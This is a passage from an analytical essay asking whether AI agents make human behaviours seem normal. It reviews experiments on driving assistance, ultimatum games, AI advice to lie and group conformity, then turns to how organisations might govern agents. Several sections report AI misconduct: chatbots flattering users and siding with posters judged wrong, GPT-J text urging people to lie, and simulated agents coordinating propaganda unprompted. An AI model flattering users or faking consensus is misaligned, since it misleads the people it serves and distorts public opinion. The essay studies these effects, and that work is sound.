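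Suppose a driver gets 100 points for an uninterrupted drive, 60 for giving way and 0 for a head-on crash. Two drivers who take turns giving way average 80 points each. Now suppose automatic steering prevents the crash by swerving both cars at the last moment, so that two drivers who both go straight get 70 each. A driver who goes straight then gets 70 or 100, depending on whether the other gives way, while a driver who gives way always gets 60. Automatic steering has turned the situation into a prisoner's dilemma, because going straight is always better for the individual even though both drivers would average more by taking turns.

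The main experiment had 240 people, with 15 pairs in each of eight conditions. In half the conditions, drivers could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
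| both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to decide for themselves, while automatic steering made the decision for them. With automatic steering, drivers sped up and sent fewer messages, and many passed each other before they could read a message.

Each condition had 150 rounds, so 24.7% is 37 rounds. One pair could take turns in up to ten rounds, so as few as four pairs could account for all 37. The 5.3% in the condition with no assistance and no messages is eight rounds, which could all come from a single pair. It is therefore safer to say that automatic steering stopped turn-taking from developing than that it destroyed an established norm.

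The drivers did not lose money either. When they could send messages, they earned about 65 cents a round with automatic steering and 56 cents without any assistance. Drivers with automatic steering also earned more than the pairs who took turns. It seems reasonable for people to abandon a norm they no longer need, and self-interest might explain the whole result.

The cars with both systems are a better test of whether another factor was involved. They stopped before swerving, which made going straight a worse choice than giving way, so taking turns should have been worthwhile again. But even with messages, pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people had stopped seeing the narrow road as a shared problem. This is plausible, but failing to coordinate was also less risky for these drivers than for drivers with no assistance, because they would not crash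 head-on.

To see whether the effect lasts, Shirado and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 60 more people. In half the pairs, the steering assistance switched off after five rounds. These drivers did not start giving way significantly more often than those who kept it. But pairs that drove unassisted from the start also needed time to work out a routine. It would be fairer to compare the first five rounds of those pairs with the rounds the other pairs drove after losing assistance. If both groups did equally well, the assistance only delayed learning. If the formerly assisted pairs did worse, it also left them with something to unlearn.

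*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found that more realistic surroundings encouraged drivers to communicate and reciprocate. But when the cars also had automatic steering, the effect of the steering outweighed that of the surroundings. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due only to the artificial game.

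### Behaving differently to train an AI

People sometimes change their conduct on purpose because an AI will learn from it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool used the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. The study had 213 participants, according to TRIADS, the university programme that funded it. Those who knew their choices would train an AI to play the game refused more unfair offers than the others did.

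People refused offers at much the same rate whether they expected to receive offers from the AI later, knew that only other participants would encounter it, or knew that nobody in the study would. Refusing could benefit the first group later, but the others gave up real money for no benefit to themselves.

The same researchers ran five experiments for *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Again, people who were training an AI refused more unfair offers. When they played again later, knowing that their choices would no longer train anything, they still refused more often than people who had never trained an AI. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

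This is some of the best evidence that a change in conduct outlasts its cause, but it has two gaps. People repeated the same game, so the experiments don't show that they became stricter about fairness anywhere else. Their motive is also uncertain. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), Treiman and colleagues distinguish an intuitive change, driven by social norms, from a deliberate one aimed at personal gain. The refusals that benefited nobody in the study are evidence against personal gain. But people may behave better whenever they know someone will use their choices, for training or anything else. A comparison group whose choices were used to teach a person would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of teaching.

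The result also matters for what AI systems learn about norms. Suppose people normally refuse a certain low offer 40% of the time, but 55% of the time while they are training an AI. The AI will learn that people are stricter than they usually are. If it then makes more generous offers, the people who receive them may come to expect more from everyone, though nobody has tested whether they do.

### From machines back to people

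Two recent experiments tested directly whether people's interactions with AI affect how they then treat other people. In Zhang, Kyung and colleagues' *AI-induced indifference* (2024), either an AI or a person first gave participants an unfair share of money or work. Participants then played a second game, in which they could give up some money to punish a *human* player who had been selfish, the kind of sanction that norms depend on.

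In all four experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with 2,425 people altogether, people were less likely to punish injustice after an AI had treated them unfairly than after a person had. In the first experiment, 12% punished after an unfair AI and 19% after an unfair person. In the last, where the choices had real consequences, the rates were 64% and 77%. The difference was about ten percentage points both a year before ChatGPT's release and a year after, so it doesn't seem to depend on how familiar people are with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to people blaming an AI less for being unfair, and so feeling less need to punish injustice afterwards.

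They describe this as AI making people indifferent, but the experiments compared unfair AIs only with unfair people. An unfair person may make people angrier and more inclined to punish the next offender. If 77% would have punished without being treated unfairly first, the AI lowered the rate, but if 64% would have, the person raised it. The difference hardly matters for a company replacing a human manager with an AI that allocates shifts, because staff would punish unfairness less often than before in either case. It matters for a company adding an AI where nobody made such decisions before.

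The second experiment was about tone. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had American supervisors work on two tasks with ChatGPT and randomly assigned each to praise its answers, blame it, express anger or stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote emails with more negative emotion than people who had praised it (average ratings of 2.21 and 1.38). Their emails also seemed more hostile and disappointed.

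This result is consistent with rudeness to machines spreading to people, but the evidence is weak. There were only 151 emails across the four groups, and participants wrote them straight after working with ChatGPT. The reported difference is between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone, so it may have arisen because praising ChatGPT made people kinder, not because blaming it made them harsher. Bernays and colleagues report no similar effect for anger, which should also have carried over if hostility in general does. Participants were also following instructions, and someone told to scold a chatbot may conclude that the experimenters want a stern email.

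Carry-over doesn't always appear. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, the AI label didn't change behavior in a later prisoner's dilemma, but it hadn't changed behavior in the public goods game either, so there was little to carry over. The most useful null result would come from an experiment in which people clearly treated machines worse than people, then treated people no worse than before.

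The idea of "robotoid humanness", from August 2026, goes well beyond this evidence. It holds that customer-service robots imitate people, people unconsciously imitate the robots in return, and over many encounters customers become more robot-like. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* says researchers have "found" that such robots can reshape how customers see themselves. But the underlying paper is entirely theoretical, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. Researchers could test the idea by sending a random half of a company's customers to AI support for several months and the other half to human staff. If the idea is right, the first group's later messages to human staff should become more uniform than the second group's.

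### Telling a new habit from a new norm

Even a lasting change may be just a habit that many people share. Shirado and colleagues suggest that if assistance alters shared norms rather than individual behaviour, its effect might persist after the assistance is switched off, because people need time to rebuild a tacit agreement. That prediction is reasonable, but habits also persist. Treiman and colleagues' participants kept refusing unfair offers even though each decided alone, with no group to agree with.

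Changing the drivers' partners would be more informative. Suppose drivers who are used to automatic steering switch to ordinary cars and meet new partners who have always taken turns. If going straight is only a habit, the drivers will keep doing it at first, even if they know how their partners drive. But if they go straight because they expect everyone else to, they should start taking turns as soon as they learn that these partners do. Such an immediate change would rule out a habit but not a convention, so the experimenter would also have to vary whether the partners would disapprove of someone who never gave way.

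The history of "delve" may involve both habit and norms. Its rise looks like a habit, since hardly anyone in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed the chatbot's vocabulary. If speakers later dropped the word because they expected listeners to think less of them for sounding like a chatbot, its decline would be closer to a norm. Word counts alone can't show whether a norm is involved, so researchers would have to ask people how they think listeners react to the word, then test whether correcting mistaken answers changes how often they use it.

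An organisation could separate habits from norms in a similar way. Suppose a company gives AI assistants to a random half of the staff in ten offices, and to nobody in ten others. At the start, 70% of requests between colleagues include "please". Three months later, the figure is still 70% in the offices without assistants, but has fallen to 50% among people with assistants. If it is still 70% among colleagues in the same offices who don't have assistants, the assistants have probably changed only their users' habits. If it has fallen to 55% among those colleagues, the change has spread from person to person, although perhaps only because people copy each other's emails.

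The company could then ask all staff whether they mind requests without "please", and how many of their colleagues they think do. Suppose 60% mind, but people guess that only 20% do. The company tells a random half of the staff the true figure. If that half starts writing "please" again and the other half doesn't, they had stopped because they thought few colleagues still minded, so their normative expectations had changed along with their behaviour. If the true figure makes no difference, leaving out "please" is probably a habit.

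## Judging whether machines make a behaviour seem normal

People may cheat more with an AI because it makes cheating easier, even if they think no differently about what others do. Normalisation requires a change in what people believe about one another. The concern that machines cause it is an argument with three steps:

1. People see machines do something or approve of it.
2. They come to believe that more people do it or approve of it.
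3. Because of that belief, they do it more themselves, or object less when others do.

The argument fails if any step does, so each needs its own evidence. For the first step, researchers have to measure how much of what people see comes from machines. For the second, they have to expose a random half of participants to the machines and then ask everyone about the people in their group. The question has to be about people because someone who watches ten chatbots lie and concludes that chatbots often lie has learned something true. For the third, they have to change only the belief, as Bicchieri and Xiao did in their money-splitting experiment, because machines can also affect conduct in other ways, such as by giving people an excuse.

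### How unnoticed agents change what people see

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in an online community post other people's photos without credit. Then 200 agents join and all do the same, and nobody notices that they are machines. The visible share rises from 10% to 25% (300 out of 1,200), so a person with an adoption threshold of 20% will stop crediting photos too. If people can recognise the agents and ignore them, the share they count stays at 10% and that person keeps crediting photos.

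People don't have to recognise every agent to keep the visible share below 20%. If *u* agents go unnoticed, the share is (100 + *u*)/(1,000 + *u*), which reaches 20% when *u* is 125, so spotting 76 of the 200 agents would be enough.

When people change their behaviour, the true share changes too. Suppose 150 people have thresholds between 10% and 25%, and all of them stop crediting photos. This brings the number who leave out the credit to 250 of the 1,000 people, or 25% even without the agents. If the community then deleted every agent, these people would still see enough others leaving out the credit to continue. If only 50 people had switched, the true share would be 15%, and those with thresholds above 15% would go back to crediting photos once the agents were gone.

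### Four roles for AI in misconduct

In 2021, the behavioural scientists Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan distinguished four roles in which AI might lead people to behave badly:

- as a *role model*, when a trader copies a trading program's manipulative strategy;
- as an *adviser*, when a program that analyses sales calls recommends deceiving customers;
- as a *partner*, when a student and a text generator produce a fake essay together;
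- as a *delegate*, when a seller leaves prices to a program and doesn't ask whether it colludes with other sellers' programs.

"Bad machines corrupt good morals" treats AI role models as the smallest concern. In the experiments available at the time, adults mostly did not conform to robots as they do to people, although children conformed more. The paper suggests that AI advisers could corrupt people about as much as human advisers do. It treats AI partners and delegates as a greater concern, because they let people profit from misconduct while feeling good about themselves. Delegating to a machine is also anonymous and hard to detect, and it keeps people at a distance from the victims.

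The order is almost reversed for normalisation. Someone can cheat through a delegate without believing that anybody else cheats, as participants may have done in Köbis and colleagues' later die-roll experiments. Role models and advisers are more likely to change beliefs, because they show or tell people what is acceptable. Delegation could still help normalise cheating later, if colleagues notice it and conclude that it is common.

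### Advice to lie

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested AI as an adviser with 1,817 people. As in the delegation experiments, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Most first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. People had written some of these texts, and GPT-J, an early language model trained further on the human texts, had written the rest. The table shows the average report when readers did not know whether a person or GPT-J had written the advice. Honest reports would average 3.5.

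| Advice | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| be honest | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| lie | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| no advice | 3.98 | 3.98 |

People who received AI advice to lie overstated their rolls by 1.09 points on average, compared with 0.48 without advice, a difference of 0.61 points or about 0.4 standard deviations. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier experiment with an older model, found a slightly larger effect of 0.52 standard deviations.

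Leib and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how common and how appropriate it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. Among participants who knew the source of their advice, those who had read advice to lie gave average ratings of 76 for common and 34 for appropriate. Those who had read advice to be honest gave average ratings of 67 and 26. The size of these differences did not change significantly when the advice came from an AI.

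These ratings are among the few direct measurements of the second step, but they have several problems. Participants gave them after reporting their rolls, so those who had lied may have excused themselves by saying that everyone does it. The study compares advice to lie with advice to be honest, and the advice to be honest may have lowered the ratings as much as the advice to lie raised them. Participants who knew that an AI had written their advice also knew that the AI had learned from other participants' advice, so they could reasonably treat what it wrote as a summary of what people think. That wouldn't be true of every machine.

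The change in beliefs also explains little of the lying. In Leib and colleagues' analysis, each extra point in people's ratings of how common lying was went with a report 0.006 points higher, other things being equal. The nine-point difference in these ratings therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.59-point gap in reports between the two kinds of AI advice. Ratings of how appropriate lying was account for less than 0.01, and ratings of how justifiable it was for about 0.09. A single rating is a crude measure of what someone believes, so the true contributions could be larger. But the advice seems to have worked mostly in other ways, perhaps by giving people an excuse for something they already wanted to do.

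### Approval from flattering models

Chatbots often tell people that they were right, though they don't often tell people to lie. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

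Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which participants received either approval or disapproval of their side in a dispute. The table shows how much approval, compared with disapproval, changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
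| imagined dispute, with a reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| live chat with an AI about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of them apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with three-quarters after disapproval. When they believed a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less, but it influenced them about as much.

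The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference between groups may come from disapproval making people humbler. It's also unclear whether the approval changed anyone's beliefs about a norm, because participants rated whether *they* had been right, and a person can feel justified while still expecting friends to disapprove.

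Flattery could still affect norms in two ways. First, participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so they may have taken the model's output as what any neutral outsider would think, which is close to a normative expectation. Second, if flattered users apologise less, the people around them will see fewer apologies and correctly conclude that apologising has become less common. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and a single written message, so nobody knows yet whether flattery has this effect in real disputes.

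### Reasons and social pressure

People can go along with a group because it convinces them or because they fear its disapproval. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared these reactions by giving people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Before answering aloud, some participants heard other people secretly working with the researchers all give the same unusual answer. Others heard that answer from a supposed AI, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. Participants also wrote down their answers privately.

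The AI influenced people much less than the human group did when it gave only an answer, but almost as much when it also gave reasons. The difference between the human group and the AI with reasons was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each condition, the AI's influence could still have been considerably weaker.

The private answers differed far more. In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud did not match what they wrote down, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. People seem to have given in to the human group without agreeing, whereas they followed the AI only when it persuaded them. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." If this is typical, machines can change what people think is right but do little to make them fear disapproval, unless people take the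 machine's answers as a sign of what other people think.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people felt more social pressure and changed their opinions more when they talked to several agents than when they talked to one. In Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people each discussed questions with three agents. When all three disagreed with a participant throughout, opinions on factual questions shifted quickly, while opinions on questions of value changed little and less consistently. This matters for the second step because "most people here credit their photos" and "most people here think one should" are both factual claims. Machines may therefore change people's beliefs about a norm more easily than people's own values. But some of Lee and Lee's participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination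 and became more attached to their original opinion.

### Invented consensus online

Agents on social media may not reveal that they are machines. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI accounts could make an opinion look like the majority view, and that people would adjust their own opinions to match. If one operator controls a thousand accounts, they reveal the views of at most one person, but readers who don't know this will count them as a thousand people.

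Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and one of their examples shows how the first step can fail. In Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Those users each saw, on average, about 230 times as much of it as other users, so the campaign hardly changed what most people saw. People ran that campaign, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove some of the limits that cost and speed place on such campaigns, but that may not be enough to change beliefs.

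*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten were assigned to promote a fictitious candidate, and they created an appearance of consensus without human direction. The researchers got similar results with 500 agents. But the "ordinary users" in the simulation were also AI agents, so the study does not show that people would believe the false consensus.

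False consensus could also make people too suspicious. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users may mistake real people for bots. If members of the photo community recognise all 200 agents but also dismiss half of the 100 people who leave out credits, they will count only 50 out of 950 people, or about 5%, leaving out credits. The behaviour the agents tried to promote then looks rarer than it is.

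### Reasons to doubt the effect

The evidence is mixed on whether people give less weight to what comes from machines. Chen and colleagues' participants were reluctant to adopt wording that they thought came from an AI, but labelling the source as AI did not weaken the effect of advice in Leib and colleagues' experiment or of flattery in Cheng and colleagues'. One explanation is that an excuse or a good argument is just as useful when it comes from a machine, whereas an example is evidence of what people do only if a person set it. If so, labels should protect people much better from machines' examples than from their advice, but none of these experiments compared the two.

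People can also think a behaviour is common without approving of it. Leib and colleagues' participants thought that lying about the die roll was common but not very appropriate, even after reading advice to lie. Agents that leave out photo credits could likewise persuade people that the omission is common, even if those people still think it wrong. People might stop crediting photos anyway, since Bicchieri and Xiao's participants followed what others did when it conflicted with what others approved of. But people who still disapprove may also keep objecting, which would make the old norm easier to restore.

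Signs of approval from machines may also be too weak to matter outside the laboratory. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to inexperienced Reddit users, from either a human-looking account or one that introduced itself as a bot. Each award came with a message that praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery. Across 2,442 observations, including a group without awards, no type of award increased activity over the next 12 hours. Users praised for empathy or integrity did not write noticeably more emotional or moral posts. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to reduce activity, but Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this could be chance. The experiment suggests that one small gesture of approval rarely changes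 what people do. It is not evidence that people discount machines, because awards from the human-looking account had no effect on activity either.

Few studies have measured these beliefs directly. Mutzner and colleagues measured expectations, but their null result concerns the AI label and doesn't show whether a machine's *behaviour* changes what people expect of one another. The evidence that AI can change how individuals behave is much stronger than the evidence that it does so by making a behaviour seem normal.

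### Spreading good conduct

Agents could spread good conduct in the same way. In the photo community, adding 200 agents that always credit photos would reduce the visible share of members who don't from 10% to 8.3%, a small change because most people already credit them. Agents can have a much larger effect when good conduct is rare. If only 10% of people credited photos, the same 200 agents would raise the visible share who do to 25%.

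In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), 29 people discussed donating to a children's charity with five agents that were openly artificial. The average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the agents' profiles resembled the participant in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and from $0.16 to $0.38 when they differed. People with similar agents also rated donating as more common and more approved of by others.

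These results are promising but very preliminary. Feng and colleagues had no group without agents, so some people may have given more simply because they had spent time talking about children in need. The questions about norms also seem to have referred to the chat group, so a participant who said donating was common there may just have been describing the agents accurately.

Good conduct may also be harder to spread when it costs people money. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, AI advice to lie had a clear effect but advice to be honest had none, perhaps because people need little encouragement to do what already benefits them. Feng and colleagues' agents did get people to give money away, but the agents combined arguments with group pressure, and several participants said they had felt pressured.

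### A study that would settle the matter

An experiment could test all three steps in groups of 20 people who write illustrated articles for a website over three weeks. Crediting a photographer takes unpaid time, and everyone can see who does it. The researchers first run a pilot to find how long crediting must take for about half of the people to skip it. They then randomly assign groups to six conditions, five of which include five agents.

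| Agents in the group | Visible share leaving out credits |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| unlabelled, and leave out credits | 60% |
| labelled, and leave out credits | 60%, or 50% if people ignore them |
| unlabelled, leave out credits and say that this is fine | 60% |
| unlabelled, and always give credit | 40% |
| labelled, and always give credit | 40%, or 50% if people ignore them |

Everyone knows that some members may be machines, but in the unlabelled conditions nobody knows which. Gaubert and colleagues also didn't tell participants in their opinion network which members were machines. Each week, before writing their next article, people guess how many of the other people in their group leave out credits and how many think this is acceptable, and they earn a bonus for accuracy. Asking first prevents people from adjusting their guesses to excuse what they have just done.

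In the third week, the researchers tell half of the groups in each condition the true figures for people alone. If mistaken beliefs caused the change, behaviour should move back in these groups but not in the others.

If the groups' average guesses vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 20 groups per condition would be enough to detect a shift of about nine points 80% of the time. That requires 2,400 people, almost exactly as many as Cheng and colleagues recruited. The third-week test splits each condition in half, so it would need twice as many groups to be equally sensitive.

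Suppose people in groups with unlabelled agents that leave out credits start to do the same. If they also raise their guesses of how many other people leave out credits, and seeing the true figures reverses the change, the agents have made the behaviour seem normal. If their guesses stay the same, they are copying the agents or using them as an excuse. If guesses about approval rise only when the agents say that leaving out credits is fine, the agents' example alone has changed what people think others do but not what they think others approve of. If labelled agents have as much effect as unlabelled ones, people are not discounting machines, so labels alone would not prevent normalisation.

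## Choosing how many agents to admit, how they behave and how they are labelled

People who run a platform, workplace or public body can't simply set its norms, but they decide how many AI agents join, how readily the agents adapt, whether the agents may sanction people, whether they are labelled, and whether their activity counts in displayed totals. The evidence on each choice comes mostly from short experiments and simulations, so it is sensible to keep every choice reversible and to decide in advance what would count as failure.

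### The share of agents

More agents can do more work, but they also have more influence on what people see as usual. They can also make it harder for a group to agree, as in Chen and colleagues' description game. An organisation can avoid this influence and still get much of the work done by limiting how often people meet the agents. Twenty agents that process invoices and report to one manager hardly affect what colleagues see each other do, whereas two that post in every channel may affect it a lot.

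Limiting the share of agents that run on any one model also helps. If agents write 20% of the messages people read and all run on the same model, one update can change that entire 20% overnight. With four models in equal use, one update would change 5% of the messages people read.

Limiting only prominent accounts would not be enough. Baronchelli points out in *Shaping new norms for AI* (2024) that people at the edges of a network play a crucial part in social movements, so bots could help start a change through many minor accounts.

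*Technohybridism* (2026) lists three signs that a way of using words has passed from machines into a group's norms: correction, expectation and codification. In an office, this could mean that colleagues correct a newcomer who doesn't write like the agents, expect the agents' style from one another, and add it to the style guide. All of this can happen without anyone knowing where the style came from. Writing styles also change without AI, so the office should look for the same signs in teams that have few agents.

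### How readily agents adapt

Agents that adapt can follow changes in a group's norms, but they may spread one person's habits, and anyone who talks to them a lot can steer them. Agents that don't adapt are more predictable but can divide a group, as Chen and colleagues' stubborn agents did.

A reasonable compromise is to let agents adapt their greetings, wording and formats, but require a named person to approve any change to rules that protect people, such as privacy rules. If the agents are too rigid, people will keep making the same corrections, or give up and do things the agents' way. If they are too flexible, a few heavy users will cause agents in different teams to behave increasingly differently. A dated log of who corrected what would reveal both problems.

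### Whether agents may sanction people

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that agents should help enforce norms. People follow many rules partly because others refuse to deal with those who break them. Suppose a supplier that ignores court orders would lose 60% of its customers. If agents did the buying for half of those customers and ignored the supplier's record, it would lose only 30%.

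The main argument against having agents reprimand people is that even a low error rate produces many unfair reprimands. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages break a norm, and an agent catches 90% of these but also objects to 2% of the acceptable messages. It will issue 90 correct reprimands and 198 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds will be mistakes. People who notice this will stop taking its reprimands seriously.

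Milder reactions to norm violations do less damage when they are mistaken, and they may also work better. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on networks of artificial agents, cites research in which telling and hinting enforced norms faster than sanctions alone. An agent could remind someone privately or decline to help, and let a human make any decision that would take away a person's money, status or access.

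Appeals are a poor measure of the agent's mistakes because many people won't bother to appeal, so someone should review a random sample of its reprimands. People may also stop objecting to violations because they expect the agent to do it. Switching off its reminders in a few teams for a month would show whether the norm holds without them.

### Whether agents carry labels

Labels let people discount agents when judging what others do. As in the photo community example, recognising even some of the agents can be enough to keep a person from copying them.

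But people may also cooperate less with an agent once they know it is one. In the cooperation experiments, this drop nearly disappeared when agents talked to people and behaved fairly. It should be largest when an agent relies on a stranger's generosity.

Leaving labels off avoids this drawback only while people don't suspect that agents are present. Baronchelli warns that if bots are everywhere, social media users may become less open to influence from anyone. That could make existing norms easier to overturn, since some models suggest that a much smaller committed minority is enough when people influence each other less.

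A label that also names the person behind the agent, such as "booking agent for Maria Ortiz", may reduce cooperation less than the label "AI agent". This would fit von Schenk and colleagues' finding about machines that earn money for a person, although their experiment did not vary the wording of labels.

To check whether labels work, an organisation can ask people how many of their *human* colleagues follow a particular practice. If the guesses are closer to the total for people and agents together than to the number of people alone, people aren't discounting the agents. If people reply less helpfully to labelled agents than to colleagues with similar requests, the labels may be the reason. Where the law requires disclosure, the organisation can still compare different wordings of the label.

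### Disclosure law and platform rules

European Union law has already settled much of this. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains four duties, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives their dates.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | providers | 2 August 2026 |
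| put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
| tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |
| visibly label deepfakes, and published text on matters of public interest | organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |

All four duties therefore now apply. The law firm COBALT notes that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change the August date for Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

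The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the first duty to agents, including bots on social networks. An agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't predict whether it will meet people, the agent should identify itself whenever contact with them is reasonably likely.

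People need not be told they are dealing with AI when it is obvious, but Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) stresses that this exception is narrow, because an average person must have "almost no doubt left". Otherwise, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, though riskier uses may need reminders.

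A workplace or public body that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as a provider. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content has no duties under Article 50, although the Commission strongly encourages it to preserve marks and labels. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Article 50 also leaves some decisions about disclosure to norms. It doesn't require an employee to tell a colleague that AI helped write an email. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It is less clear whether an agent that only clicks "like" has to identify itself, because the Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange.

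Platforms introduced many rules of their own in 2026, mostly about AI-made content rather than accounts that agents run. Instagram comes closest to a rule for agents by limiting recommendations for AI-generated influencer profiles that don't disclose what they are (Clarke, 2026, *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*). In December, Facebook changed its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). X is testing software that detects and tags posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

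Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, adds that Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its short-video feed. Instagram and Facebook reduce the reach of *unlabelled* content, which gives creators a reason to disclose that they used AI. Snapchat's rule applies to labelled videos too, so creators have a reason to hide their use of AI, as did the office workers whose colleagues rated them as lazy for admitting it.

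### Whether agents count in displayed totals

Likes and votes affect people's beliefs about what others do and approve of. Suppose a proposal on a company's suggestion board has 15 votes from people and 45 from agents. If the board shows only the total of 60, the proposal looks popular. Showing the two counts separately lets readers judge its popularity for themselves.

Excluding agents is the simplest protection, but some agents vote on behalf of people who have no time to read every proposal. The board could instead count one vote per person, however many agents each person uses. If three people who hadn't voted themselves ran 15 agents each, their 45 votes would count as three, and the proposal would have 18 votes in total.

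Hiding agents' votes from readers achieves little if the ranking software still counts them, because the proposals that agents voted for will stay at the top of the page. Highly ranked proposals that few people support when asked would be a sign of failure. A public body should be stricter than a company running a suggestion board, since a distorted consultation can affect people who never took part.

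### Who may decide

Baronchelli distinguishes three ways in which new norms arise, using "norm" broadly enough to include laws and conventions.

*Formal authorities*, such as governments, can enforce their decisions, but they may misjudge a new technology. A British law of 1865, which lasted 31 years, limited self-propelled vehicles to two miles an hour in cities and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag.

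*Informal institutions*, such as universities and scientific journals, can recommend a norm but enforce it only among their own members. They have to react as soon as a tool appears, so they write rules for the technology that exists at the time. They also copy each other, which can turn the first or most prestigious institution's rule into everyone's standard.

In *spontaneous agreement*, people settle on a norm by coordinating with those around them. Several norms may compete for a long time before one suddenly wins, and the winner is not necessarily the best. Baronchelli gives the example of declaring that ChatGPT edited a scientific paper, a custom that could disadvantage researchers who aren't native English speakers.

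The three routes also differ in speed. Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, studied 2,541 changes in linguistic conventions over two centuries. Changes took hold more slowly and smoothly when an informal institution recommended them than when an authority enforced them. Spontaneous changes also started slowly, and committed activists helped them spread.

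Baronchelli is mainly concerned that AI changes much faster than norms form. If a profession takes three years to agree on how to use certain chatbots, nobody may be using those chatbots by then. Rules about a purpose, such as "say who is responsible for this message", are likely to last longer than rules about a particular tool. Giving rules an expiry date would force someone to reconsider them.

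A workplace or platform is usually an informal institution in this scheme, while a public body may be a formal authority. How much say people need should depend partly on how easily they can leave. Users can leave a forum that lets agents reprimand people, but taxpayers have to deal with the tax office. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that companies as well as governments can commission democratic processes. For example, a company could let a randomly chosen panel of staff decide which norms its agents may enforce, although managers could still influence the result by choosing the questions.

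### Institutions that state norms for agents

Whoever decides, no set of instructions can cover every case an agent will meet. People handle gaps like this by asking what their community would accept, and they have courts, colleagues and advisers to help. Hadfield and colleagues propose similar institutions for agents, which would work roughly as follows:

1. A citizens' assembly, expert panel or jury writes down what the community expects of agents. A democratic procedure, rather than an AI developer, determines who takes part.
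2. The institution turns these standards into examples that developers can use in training.
3. An agent that is unsure about a case asks the institution while it works. It receives a human jury's judgement, or a prediction of what such a jury would decide.
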